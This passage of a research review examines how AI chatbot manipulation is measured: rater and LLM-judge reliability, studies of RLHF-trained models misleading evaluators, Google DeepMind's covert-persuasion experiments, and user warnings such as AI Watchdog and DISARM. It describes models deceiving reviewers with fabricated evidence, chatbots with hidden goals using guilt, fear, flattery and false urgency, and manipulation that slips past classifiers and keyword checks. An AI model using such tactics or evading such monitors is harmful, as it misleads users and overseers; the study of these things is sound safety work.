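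Averaging ratings from more reviewers can make them more reliable. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) examined expert ratings of simulated counselling in Japanese. On four of the five measures, a single expert's reliability was only 0.20 to 0.26, while the estimates for averaged ratings were 0.79 to 0.84. Those higher estimates are only descriptive, because the group of 8 to 10 experts varied between transcripts. On the fifth measure, the estimate for averaged ratings was only 0.30. A larger panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes and moods, but averaging can't settle whether safety or engagement should come first. Jafari and colleagues argue that developers should preserve such disagreements instead of averaging them away.

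The right way to resolve a disagreement therefore depends on its cause. If one reviewer missed a sentence, a second reading will settle it. If the rubric was ambiguous, the team should rewrite it and rate the affected conversations again. If reviewers disagree about what good care is, the team should keep both ratings and send the case to a named person with the authority to decide. For suicide and self-harm, one clinician's serious objection could be enough to send a case to that person. This would cause more false alarms, but that is probably better than letting two lenient raters outvote a correct one.

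Disagreement among raters affects comparisons between models less than it affects judgments against a fixed pass mark. A harsh rater is usually harsh to both models, so the difference between their scores may still be informative if the same people rate both.

### Checking an LLM judge against people

Developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies, for the many conversations nobody has time to read. To validate a judge, the team gives it the human reviewers' instructions and has it grade conversations the reviewers have already rated, without showing it their ratings. These conversations should be different from the ones used to refine the judge's instructions. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) followed this basic design on a large scale, with LLM judges and three psychiatrically trained experts rating responses in the same 1,000 conversations.

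The team then needs to compare the ratings category by category. Three human annotators labelled 1,680 DarkBench examples, and Kran and colleagues compared their labels with those of three LLM judges. Kappa was at least 0.90 for harmful generation with every judge, but for sycophancy it ranged from 0.73 with GPT-4o to 0.27 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini and the humans gave the same answer on 89 per cent of the sycophancy examples, but of the examples that either flagged, both flagged only a fifth. Gemini was also more lenient than the other judges about brand bias in Google's own models.

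Naming specific tactics seems to be even harder. Shen and colleagues' judge correlated moderately with human ratings (0.57). The classifier in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* agreed with the human labels barely more than chance, with kappas of 0.01 to 0.11. The researchers dropped it and instead took the labels from the manipulative chatbot's own plan, which outside reviewers of a real product wouldn't have.

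The direction of a judge's errors also matters. In the Japanese counselling study, experts criticised shallow emotional reflection, while the LLM judges often rewarded a respectful tone and coherent structure. The café chatbot had both qualities, so a judge with this bias could easily approve it.

### When the reviewers are misled

Validation against human ratings is only as reliable as the raters, and chatbots can mislead them too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave an early warning of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give replies that people approve of, usually with an automatic score that predicts their approval.

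In one study's main task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They had practised beforehand, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether they were seeing the model from before or after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one version of the experiment, they accepted 41.0 per cent of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1 per cent after it, although the model had barely become more accurate. It had learned to support wrong answers with fabricated or selective evidence. In a programming task with a ten-minute limit, the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

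A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the explanation. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The automatic score didn't take the passage into account either. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and learned to sound right instead. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and made some other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training and the apparent gaming of the score disappeared.

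Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, and they still accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. But the increases that Wen and colleagues measured are now weak evidence about what ordinary training does. The faults were in the model's training, not in how the evaluators read. Evaluators accepted 41 to 47 per cent of the wrong answers in the reading task even before RLHF, which is still evidence that hurried review is unreliable.

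More time would have helped, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is too much to read properly in three minutes. Groups of three to five people who read without a time limit produced the correct answers, so the questions were answerable. A developer that gives reviewers a few minutes for a long conversation should expect them to miss things that a reader with more time would catch.

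Expertise helps reviewers most when they judge factual claims. The health chatbot claimed that people who put off counting calories "almost always end up ill". A dietitian would know this is false, but a lay reviewer might find it plausible. Experts are less likely to agree on how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress, as the three psychiatrists showed.

Reviewers can find some errors only with evidence from outside the reply. The programming evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, while the benchmark averaged 34 tests per problem and could expose faults that theirs missed. Reviewers of manipulation need similar checks, such as looking up a cited study or reading the operator's hidden instructions. A reviewer can't tell from the health chatbot's message alone whether the woman's place on the programme really expires at midnight, so somebody has to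 ask the company.

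## How the effect on people is measured

A transcript doesn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Suppose the woman in the earlier example signs up for calorie counting after the guilt trip. She may have given in to the guilt, or she may have half decided to sign up before she opened the app, and the transcript would look the same either way.

A controlled experiment avoids this problem by comparing groups. Researchers recruit many people, randomly assign some of them to talk to the chatbot, and count how many in each group do the behavior being studied. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average in mood, knowledge and prior inclination, so a difference too large to be explained by luck is probably due to the chatbot. The experiment can estimate how many people the chatbot swayed, but it can't identify which ones.

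The comparison group matters because people often change their minds anyway. In one part of the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, 31 per cent of people who initially opposed a side switched to it after reading a set of cards about it. Measuring only the chatbot users would have meant crediting the chatbot with changes that cards could have produced.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

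The study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. The researchers recruited participants through websites that pay people for small online tasks, and ran one experiment for each combination of country and domain (public policy, finance or health).

Participants in each domain were split about equally among three conditions. In two of them, the model had a covert goal. It was told to use manipulative cues under "explicit steering" and not to deceive anyone under "non-explicit steering". The control group had no conversation and instead turned over information cards, which also favoured one side.

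Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged at least five messages with the model, or read the cards, and rated their view again. If a participant began on the side opposite to the one the model or cards favoured, their belief counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint. For everyone else, a belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

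Each participant then had two chances to act. In the policy experiments, on topics such as police use of live facial recognition, they could sign a petition and give part of a £3 bonus (or the local equivalent) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a professional adviser and stake a small bonus on their strategy. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, one stronger but with more worrying side effects, and could ask to consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

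The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictional. An internal review board at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Every participant received a debriefing with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. The debriefing probably mattered most in the policy experiments, where the model argued about real laws that participants might later vote on.

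### Reading an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. If 30 per cent of chatbot users sign a petition, their odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. If 20 per cent of card readers sign, their odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The odds ratio is 0.43 / 0.25, or about 1.7. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and a ratio below 1 means the chatbot users were less likely to sign.

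An odds ratio is easy to mistake for a ratio of percentages, which is only 1.5 in this example. The two can differ much more. Under explicit steering, 49 per cent of the eligible finance participants strengthened their belief, compared with 17 per cent of card readers. The ratio of those percentages is just under three, but the odds ratio is 4.76.

The table gives the odds ratios for explicit steering and then non-explicit steering, each compared with the cards. An asterisk marks an odds ratio whose 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, excludes 1.

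| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Belief flipped | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
| Signed petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

### What moved, and what didn't

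In public policy, the model changed opinions and got more people to sign petitions, but it had no clear effect on donations. About 15 per cent of people in each chatbot group gave money, compared with 12 per cent of those who read cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effects were largest in finance. Under explicit steering, 62 per cent of people staked their bonus on the strategy they had chosen, compared with 52 per cent of those who read cards. The model didn't clearly make people more likely to ask for an adviser, but this is an odd measure of successful manipulation, because consulting a professional is a sensible thing to do after being talked into a bad investment.

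The odds ratio for strengthened beliefs is so high in finance because the finance cards had little effect. They strengthened beliefs in 17 per cent of readers, against 47 per cent for the policy cards and 58 per cent for the health cards. The ratio therefore doesn't show that people are most gullible about money. Under explicit steering, beliefs strengthened in 49 per cent of eligible participants in finance, which is lower than the 56 per cent in policy and 59 per cent in health. The flips are better evidence that finance is different, since 65 per cent of eligible participants flipped there under explicit steering, compared with 55 per cent in health.

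On one health measure, however, the chatbot did worse than the cards. Under non-explicit steering, 50 per cent of eligible participants strengthened their preference for a supplement, compared with 58 per cent of those given the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to the information it was given. Participants did find it less helpful on health, rating it 2.7 out of 5 under non-explicit steering, against 3.9 in finance and more than 4 in policy. The cards may also have been unusually convincing because they were presented as reviews from a focus group.

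Explicit steering removed this disadvantage and flipped more preferences than the cards did. A tester who tried only the milder instructions would have concluded that the model was harmless in the health domain and underestimated what an operator with worse intentions could do with it.

### What the Indian results show

Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of the 12 comparisons in the appendix. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to sign, donate, ask for advice or pay for a trial.

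Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test for manipulation in the countries where people will use a system. That is sensible advice, but the country comparisons support it less than they appear to, because they pool all three conditions, including the people who only read cards. They show that Indian participants changed their beliefs and acted at different rates overall, but not that the chatbot affected them differently. The policies, funds and bonuses also differed between countries, and a few pounds may matter more to some participants than to others. To find out whether Indians are more or less susceptible, researchers would need to compare the difference in results between chatbot and cards in India with the same difference elsewhere.

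### Eight cues and an unreliable judge

The researchers measured propensity by counting eight cues. They took these cues from earlier work by El-Sayed and colleagues, after consulting outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics.

| Cue | What counts |
|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that they have acted badly, or would do so by refusing |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a real danger or inventing one |
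| Othering and maligning | Setting up an out-group and giving it bad qualities or unfair blame |
| Doubt in the environment | Undermining trust in the people, media or institutions around the user |
| Doubt in the user's perception | Undermining trust in the user's own judgement, abilities or memory |
| False promises | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of a person, a group or society |
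| False urgency or scarcity | Rushing a decision with a deadline or a claim of short supply |

The list fits the health chatbot's guilt trip and false deadline well, but has no cue for flattery or sycophancy, so it fits the café chatbot less well. A judge might flag only the remark about the cautious accountant, as doubt in the environment.

To check the LLM judge that did the counting, Akbulut and colleagues assembled 499 replies from 271 conversations and collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers, along with others from experts and their own team. On clear examples labelled by experts, the judge was right 94.8 per cent of the time. Its precision, the share of its flags that the experts confirmed, was 0.928, and its recall, the share of the experts' flags that it caught, was 0.938.

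The judge did much worse on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of it had flagged. Many were borderline cases, and none were obviously innocent. Two people labelled each reply, and against their labels the judge had an accuracy of 57.3 per cent and a precision of 0.699.

Experts then labelled a small sample of the hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046, slightly worse than chance, between the experts and lay people. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge has captured a more stable, if conservative, idea of the cues. That seems generous, because an alpha of 0.15 is poor even for borderline cases, and the figure for lay people is at least as much a reason to distrust their labels as to trust the judge.

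The judge found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, maligning and appeals to guilt. These rates come only from the policy experiments, because the researchers had validated the judge only on policy conversations.

The gap between 30.3 and 8.8 is probably real, because the judge doesn't seem to raise many false alarms on ordinary replies. In a separate set of simulated conversations, where a second model played the user, the judge flagged only 1.9 per cent of replies from a model that was simply trying to help the user decide. The exact rates are less certain, particularly the lower one, since a few false alarms would make up a larger share of it.

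Cues were also far more common in the simulated conversations than in the real ones, appearing in 64.5 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to simulated users behaving differently from people. They could also prompt the model more aggressively because no humans were present. A developer that tests only on simulated users therefore can't assume that cue rates will be the same with customers.

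### Why more cues did not mean more influence

Cues don't seem to account for most of the persuasion, because the explicitly steered model used them more than three times as often as the non-explicitly steered model but was not much more persuasive in policy. Beliefs strengthened in 56 per cent of eligible participants under explicit steering and 55 per cent under non-explicit steering, and 40 and 39 per cent, respectively, signed the petition. Across all domains and outcomes, explicit steering had a detectably larger effect in only 3 of 12 comparisons, one in finance and two in health.

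A likely explanation is that much of the persuasion already came from honest argument. The model could argue for its side in both conditions, and earlier experiments cited in the paper found that replies rich in facts were the most persuasive. If so, adding a guilt trip to six decent arguments may make them only slightly more persuasive.

An experiment of this size can miss a small effect, so the lack of a detectable difference doesn't prove that the cues had none. Cues in finance and health are also hard to assess because nobody counted them there. Explicit steering presumably produced more of them, but we don't know how many more.

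Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual cues. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations that maligned others or cast doubt on the person's environment. The model chose when to use each cue, and it may well have used guilt when someone was already resisting, so the correlation doesn't show that guilt trips backfire. The researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

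To measure what a guilt trip does to people, researchers have to control who receives one. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) does this with 120 participants, who each completed twelve tasks, some with manipulative replies and some with neutral replies of comparable meaning. For the health chatbot, this would mean giving all users the same advice but adding "I'm a little hurt" for only half of them.

Cue counts are therefore a poor way to decide which products need testing on people. In the policy domain, the two models changed opinions to a similar degree, but a reviewer who relied on cues would have rated the explicitly steered model over three times worse and might have cleared the other.

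### When the control group also talks to a chatbot

Comparing a chatbot with cards doesn't separate the effect of the covert goal from the effect of having a conversation. In finance, for instance, people may have understood the funds better because they could ask questions about them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving the control group a chatbot too.

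The study's 233 participants each worked through three imaginary situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o. One version of the model was set up to help, a second had a hidden objective to push a particular harmful option, and a third had the same objective and a list of eleven manipulation tactics, including flattery, urgency and gaslighting.

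In the emotional situations, 12.8 per cent of decisions shifted to a harmful option with the helpful version, 42.3 per cent with the hidden objective, and 41.5 per cent with the objective and the tactics. The odds ratio for the hidden objective compared with the helpful version is about 5. The financial figures are less certain because the paper's abstract gives 35.8, 62.3 and 59.6 per cent, while its results section gives 28.3, 61.4 and 59.6. The odds ratio for the hidden objective is about 3 on the first set of figures and 4 on the second, so the effect is large either way. Some of these shifts were from an option that was already harmful.

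Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm without sophisticated tactics, but their model's instructions also offered it 100 points for success, listed the participant's personality traits, and told it to consider the related vulnerabilities. This is closer to DeepMind's explicit steering condition than to its milder one. The experiment shows that a list of tactics adds little once a model has been told to look for weaknesses. An overseer who searched an operator's instructions for words like "guilt" and "urgency" would find none in such a prompt.

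The two studies' odds ratios can't be ranked against each other because they measure different comparisons. Sabour's study compares a manipulative adviser with a helpful one, while DeepMind's compares having a one-sided conversation with reading one-sided text.

### Effects that take weeks

Both studies measured people just before and just after a conversation, so they can't detect emotional reliance, which builds over weeks or months. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial of 981 people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The trial randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic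 they liked).

Fang and colleagues studied people who used a chatbot for a month. The chatbot had not been told to manipulate anyone. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so they can't rule out that holidays or the season caused both changes.

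Participants who talked to the chatbot more were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. This is only a correlation, since participants chose how long to talk. A chatbot may make people lonely, but lonely people also have more reason to talk to one.

The comparisons between conditions are better evidence, though the differences are small. Voice users were less lonely than text users by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale and less dependent by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale, but these advantages faded with heavy use. Participants who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. These results still call for caution because the analysis adjusts for time spent with the chatbot, and the voices led people to talk for longer. Comparing only people who talked for equally long means no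 longer comparing the randomly assigned groups.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. These results are reassuring about three weeks of use by ordinary participants, but less so about people who have relied on a companion for years.

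*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) instead had existing ChatGPT users stop using it. The drop in loneliness relative to the control group was larger among people who had held an account for longer. It did not detectably vary with how much time people had been spending with AI each day, which is some evidence against the idea that heavy daily use causes the harm.

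The longest follow-up is *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart. It links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. The study did not randomise participants, and only 439 of the original 1,182 took the second survey. The analysis corrects for the dropout statistically, but it is hard to be confident about the 63 per cent who left.

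### How far the results carry

The stakes in DeepMind's experiments were a few pounds and some invented products. Participants in the policy experiments couldn't leave the browser window, so they couldn't check claims. Someone deciding what to do with a real pension could wait a day or ask a relative, which suggests that the experiments exaggerate the danger. But that person might also have confided in the same chatbot for a year, and the experiments may understate the danger because they used only five messages from an unfamiliar one. It isn't clear which difference matters more.

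*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own announcement, is a little inconsistent about what the method can measure. It presents the method as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but it is safer to rely on its warning that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

Paid participants know they are in a study, and some will go along with whatever the researchers seem to want. A control group removes part of this problem, but a chatbot that keeps recommending the risky fund makes the desired answer more obvious than a card does. Participants are also healthier than the people overseers worry about most. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness. This was ethically right, but it leaves out much of what makes a context sensitive.

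An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 20 per cent of people would buy a product anyway, and a chatbot manipulates 2 per cent of the rest into buying it. The share who buy rises to 21.6 per cent, an odds ratio of 1.10. With about 1,100 people in each group, roughly the size of DeepMind's groups for its measures of behaviour, a difference that small would be indistinguishable from chance. Yet among ten million users, the chatbot would have manipulated 160,000 people into buying the product.

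None of these experiments fully separates manipulation from rational persuasion, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". It would help to add a group that talks to an honest advocate, a chatbot that announces which side it is on and uses only accurate arguments. The additional effect of a covert, guilt-tripping version would be a much better estimate of the effect of manipulation.

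Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm on purpose, however well they design a study, so overseers have to guess how small changes in belief and spending relate to the significant harm that Article 5 requires. King writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video and systems that can act for the user. Asking existing users to stop, as the deactivation experiment did, avoids exposing anyone to a new danger. But this works only for a product that people already use, so any harm will have begun before the study.

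## Whether users notice manipulation, and what warnings change

A controlled experiment can take months and doesn't protect people who are already talking to the chatbot. Users are conveniently placed to oversee it because they are there from the first message, but they often don't notice manipulation, and noticing it often doesn't protect them. A well-timed warning seems to help.

### How many people notice

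Whether users notice manipulation depends a good deal on how obvious it is. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 steered shoppers towards one of two products in an imaginary purchase, and about 61 per cent of them noticed. In a more realistic experiment with newer models, far fewer did.

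Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, a random fifth of which were sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero.

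| How readers met the sponsored books | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format by itself made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of readers who chose a sponsored book. Only 22.3 per cent of the readers who used the openly persuasive chatbot said they had noticed any bias. Those who noticed could usually tell which books it was promoting.

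Much of the persuasion was hard to see because it was in how the chatbot described the books that weren't sponsored. The best predictors of a user choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the alternatives and flat, brief descriptions of them. The chatbot rarely made things up. A reader who gets a lively paragraph about one novel and a dull sentence about another can't tell that the second deserved better unless she has read it.

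Flattery is easy to miss for a different reason: people expect it. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people a manipulative reply and a neutral one in each of eleven scenarios. Participants readily objected to false authority, sexual role-play and intrusions on their privacy. They often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. They had a neutral reply for comparison, which the man with the café never had.

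### Noticing without resisting

The "Sponsored" labels are the closest these experiments come to telling people outright, yet 55.5 per cent of readers still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent without labels. The drop was not statistically significant. However, the standard errors are consistent with a true reduction of about 12 points, and the two groups took part a few weeks apart, so the result does not establish that labels do nothing.

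Werner and colleagues similarly found that about 36 per cent of their shoppers would have chosen differently if the chatbot had steered the other way. The effect was weaker among people who had noticed the steering, but it did not disappear.

A user who learns that a chatbot is promoting one book still doesn't know which of the others she would have enjoyed more. She has only the chatbot's account of the alternatives, and she may reasonably like the sponsored book anyway.

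Salvi and colleagues go further and argue that the chatbot produced genuine conviction. They offered each reader a dollar instead of the book, and readers the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. But between 61 and 70 per cent of readers in every group had already taken the dollar, although the average book cost $7.40. Few readers seem to have cared much about their choice, so the test is weak evidence of conviction.

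People also follow chatbots' advice on more serious matters. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) with 6,474 participants, in which up to 79 per cent followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. For high-stakes recommendations, the figure was still above 60 per cent. These figures are self-reported, according to *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots.

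Following advice isn't evidence of manipulation, since much of the advice may have been sound. *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. This result is mildly reassuring about clumsy manipulation, but less so about a chatbot that can make a poor reason look good.

### A warning during the conversation

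If users can't reliably notice manipulation, a second system could monitor the conversation for them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate classifier model flags a reply as manipulative. It then shows the suspected tactic and prompts the user to think again, without telling them what to decide.

The researchers tested it on 150 Americans in five groups of 30. Participants planned a week in Paris and then researched a presentation about social media. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate them in 10 of its 28 replies, each followed by a choice. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that had a lower Google rating and a higher price than the alternative. Compliance is the share of these choices in which participants took the option the chatbot steered them toward. They could also flag any reply they thought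 was manipulative.

| Group | Manipulative replies flagged | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus a writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Immediate warning, easy to dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Immediate warning, written response required | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Eighty per cent of participants flagged no manipulative replies. They probably noticed more than this suggests, because someone may see through a compliment without flagging it, and a person whose dog has just barked has little reason to report the same thing again. But when the researchers asked afterwards how much manipulation there had been, the groups gave similar answers.

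Only the easily dismissed warning clearly reduced compliance. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got this warning. The briefings may have helped too, but groups of 30 are too small to tell.

Requiring a written response showed no added benefit. It may have weakened the warning, though the difference between the two warning groups could be due to chance. The requirement also demanded little, since participants could type anything and continue.

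People complied most often after flattery, in 77.0 per cent of cases, and flagged only 4.0 per cent of the flattering replies. They were best at spotting claims to human experience, such as a memory of the smell of bread, but they flagged only 14.0 per cent of these and complied in 73.3 per cent of cases. They flagged only 2.0 per cent of replies that slipped in a topic the user hadn't raised, and the same share of replies that encouraged something harmful. People complied least often after biased comparisons, in 29.3 per cent of cases, perhaps because two named options are easy to check against each other.

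These figures don't measure how well each tactic works, because nobody received the same suggestions without the manipulation. People may accept a decent idea for a museum visit whether or not a compliment comes first.

### How accurate the watchdog was

The two lead researchers checked a random sample of 150 replies without seeing the script. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 replies that were supposed to contain it, and in 2 of the 99 that weren't supposed to. They agreed on 90.7 per cent of the replies, with a kappa of 0.78, which is much better agreement than reviewers usually reach on manipulative tactics. The task must have been easier for them because the scripted examples were fairly blatant and they had designed the study.

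The classifier did worse. It matched the script on 92 per cent of replies when the researchers selected it from nine candidates, but on about 80 per cent during the experiment. In the group with the easily dismissed warning, it missed on average 1.3 of the 10 scripted manipulations and flagged 4.1 replies that were meant to be honest, which made up almost a third of its alarms. A few of those replies may have contained unplanned manipulation, but the human check suggests that most did not.

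So the warning that worked was often wrong, and it may have worked partly by making people warier of the chatbot in general. The compliance figures don't show whether it did, because they cover only the manipulative replies and not the sound suggestions in between.

### An interface that knew the chatbot's plan

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface, called DISARM, that gave users much more information. The study's 488 participants each asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics, and the chatbot secretly pushed a harmful aim. For example, it might steer someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Each participant sent seven to ten messages, and about half had DISARM.

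After the chatbot's third reply, these users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click on the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name in the PUPPET taxonomy, how it might work on them and its hidden aim. They could also open a running summary of the whole conversation.

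Participants rated how true a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the chat. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, or 78 per cent less. With DISARM, they also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7, against 4.30) and were less inclined to act on it (3.23, against 4.24).

DISARM's interface displayed the chatbot's own plan for each reply, including the tactic and the hidden aim, rather than detecting these itself, because a classifier that read only the text had failed. A monitor for a real product wouldn't have that plan. The 78 per cent is therefore evidence that nearly perfect information can help users, but not that anyone can yet supply such information.

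It is also unclear which part of DISARM helped. The notice alone may account for much of the improvement, since a warning in the researchers' own software that a chatbot could be manipulative strongly hints at how to answer the next questionnaire. A comparison group that saw only the notice would have been useful.

### How people pushed back

The researchers sorted the 1,927 messages from DISARM users by how the users responded to the chatbot. Users offered no resistance in 40.5 per cent of the messages, but that figure includes messages sent before the first warning appeared. In another 28.4 per cent, they disputed what the chatbot had written, usually by questioning its logic or explaining that the advice didn't suit their circumstances. They challenged its motives in only 4.6 per cent and directly ordered it to stop manipulating in 0.4 per cent.

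A further 24.0 per cent tried to change how the chatbot responded, for example by asking for other options or telling it to "stop pushing the paid apps". Nearly half of these messages only asked for something more specific. One user wanted the names of particular stocks, which is hard to see as resistance if the chatbot was pushing risky investments.

People who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's position (a correlation of 0.28). Challenging the chatbot's motives was not reliably linked to which direction people moved. These results don't show which response works best, because people who were already hard to persuade probably argued more.

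### Why the two studies came out differently

Taken at face value, DISARM removed 78 per cent of the chatbot's influence and AI Watchdog's best warning removed about 25 per cent, or 18 of 71.7 points. But the two percentages have different baselines. People who talk to no chatbot would probably change their beliefs little over half an hour, so the chatbot may have caused nearly all of the 15.3-point change in belief. But people accept many suggestions even from an honest chatbot. If they would have accepted half of the suggestions in the AI Watchdog study anyway, the manipulation added 21.7 points to compliance and the warning removed 18 of them, or 83 per cent. Nobody knows the true baseline, so the two safeguards can't be ranked.

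The two also differ. DISARM had no detection errors from a classifier, while AI Watchdog raised false alarms throughout. DISARM's chatbot also pursued a hidden aim that users could learn about and discount. AI Watchdog's chatbot used a series of tactics with no common purpose, so there was less for a warning to explain.

The studies also disagree about awareness. DISARM's users rated the advice as more biased and were less influenced by it, while AI Watchdog's best warning changed what people chose without making them report more manipulation. Some shoppers also noticed the manipulation and followed the chatbot anyway, which suggests that noticing manipulation and resisting it are separate. A warning may just slow users down long enough to compare two hotels and pick the better one, even if they never decide that the chatbot was manipulating them.

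Noticing manipulation and complying with it also seem to be linked to different traits. In the AI Watchdog study, people who were better at recognising misinformation flagged slightly more manipulative replies but complied just as often. People who trusted AI more complied more and reported less manipulation, although the researchers measured trust only after the conversation. Developers therefore can't assume that users who report manipulation are safe from it, or that users who report nothing haven't been manipulated.

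### Professionals who approve the advice

A professional who checks a chatbot's advice has training and some distance from the conversation, but she is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it properly. Explanations of the recommendation do not reliably prevent this. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. In five other experiments from that year, with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task.

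This suggests that a marked passage would be more useful to the dietitian than a transcript of sixty messages. If checking the transcript takes longer than interviewing the patient again, she will probably do neither on a busy afternoon.

Making people commit to their own judgement before they see the recommendation is more promising. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means adding steps that interrupt automatic acceptance. In earlier research that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least for single decisions.

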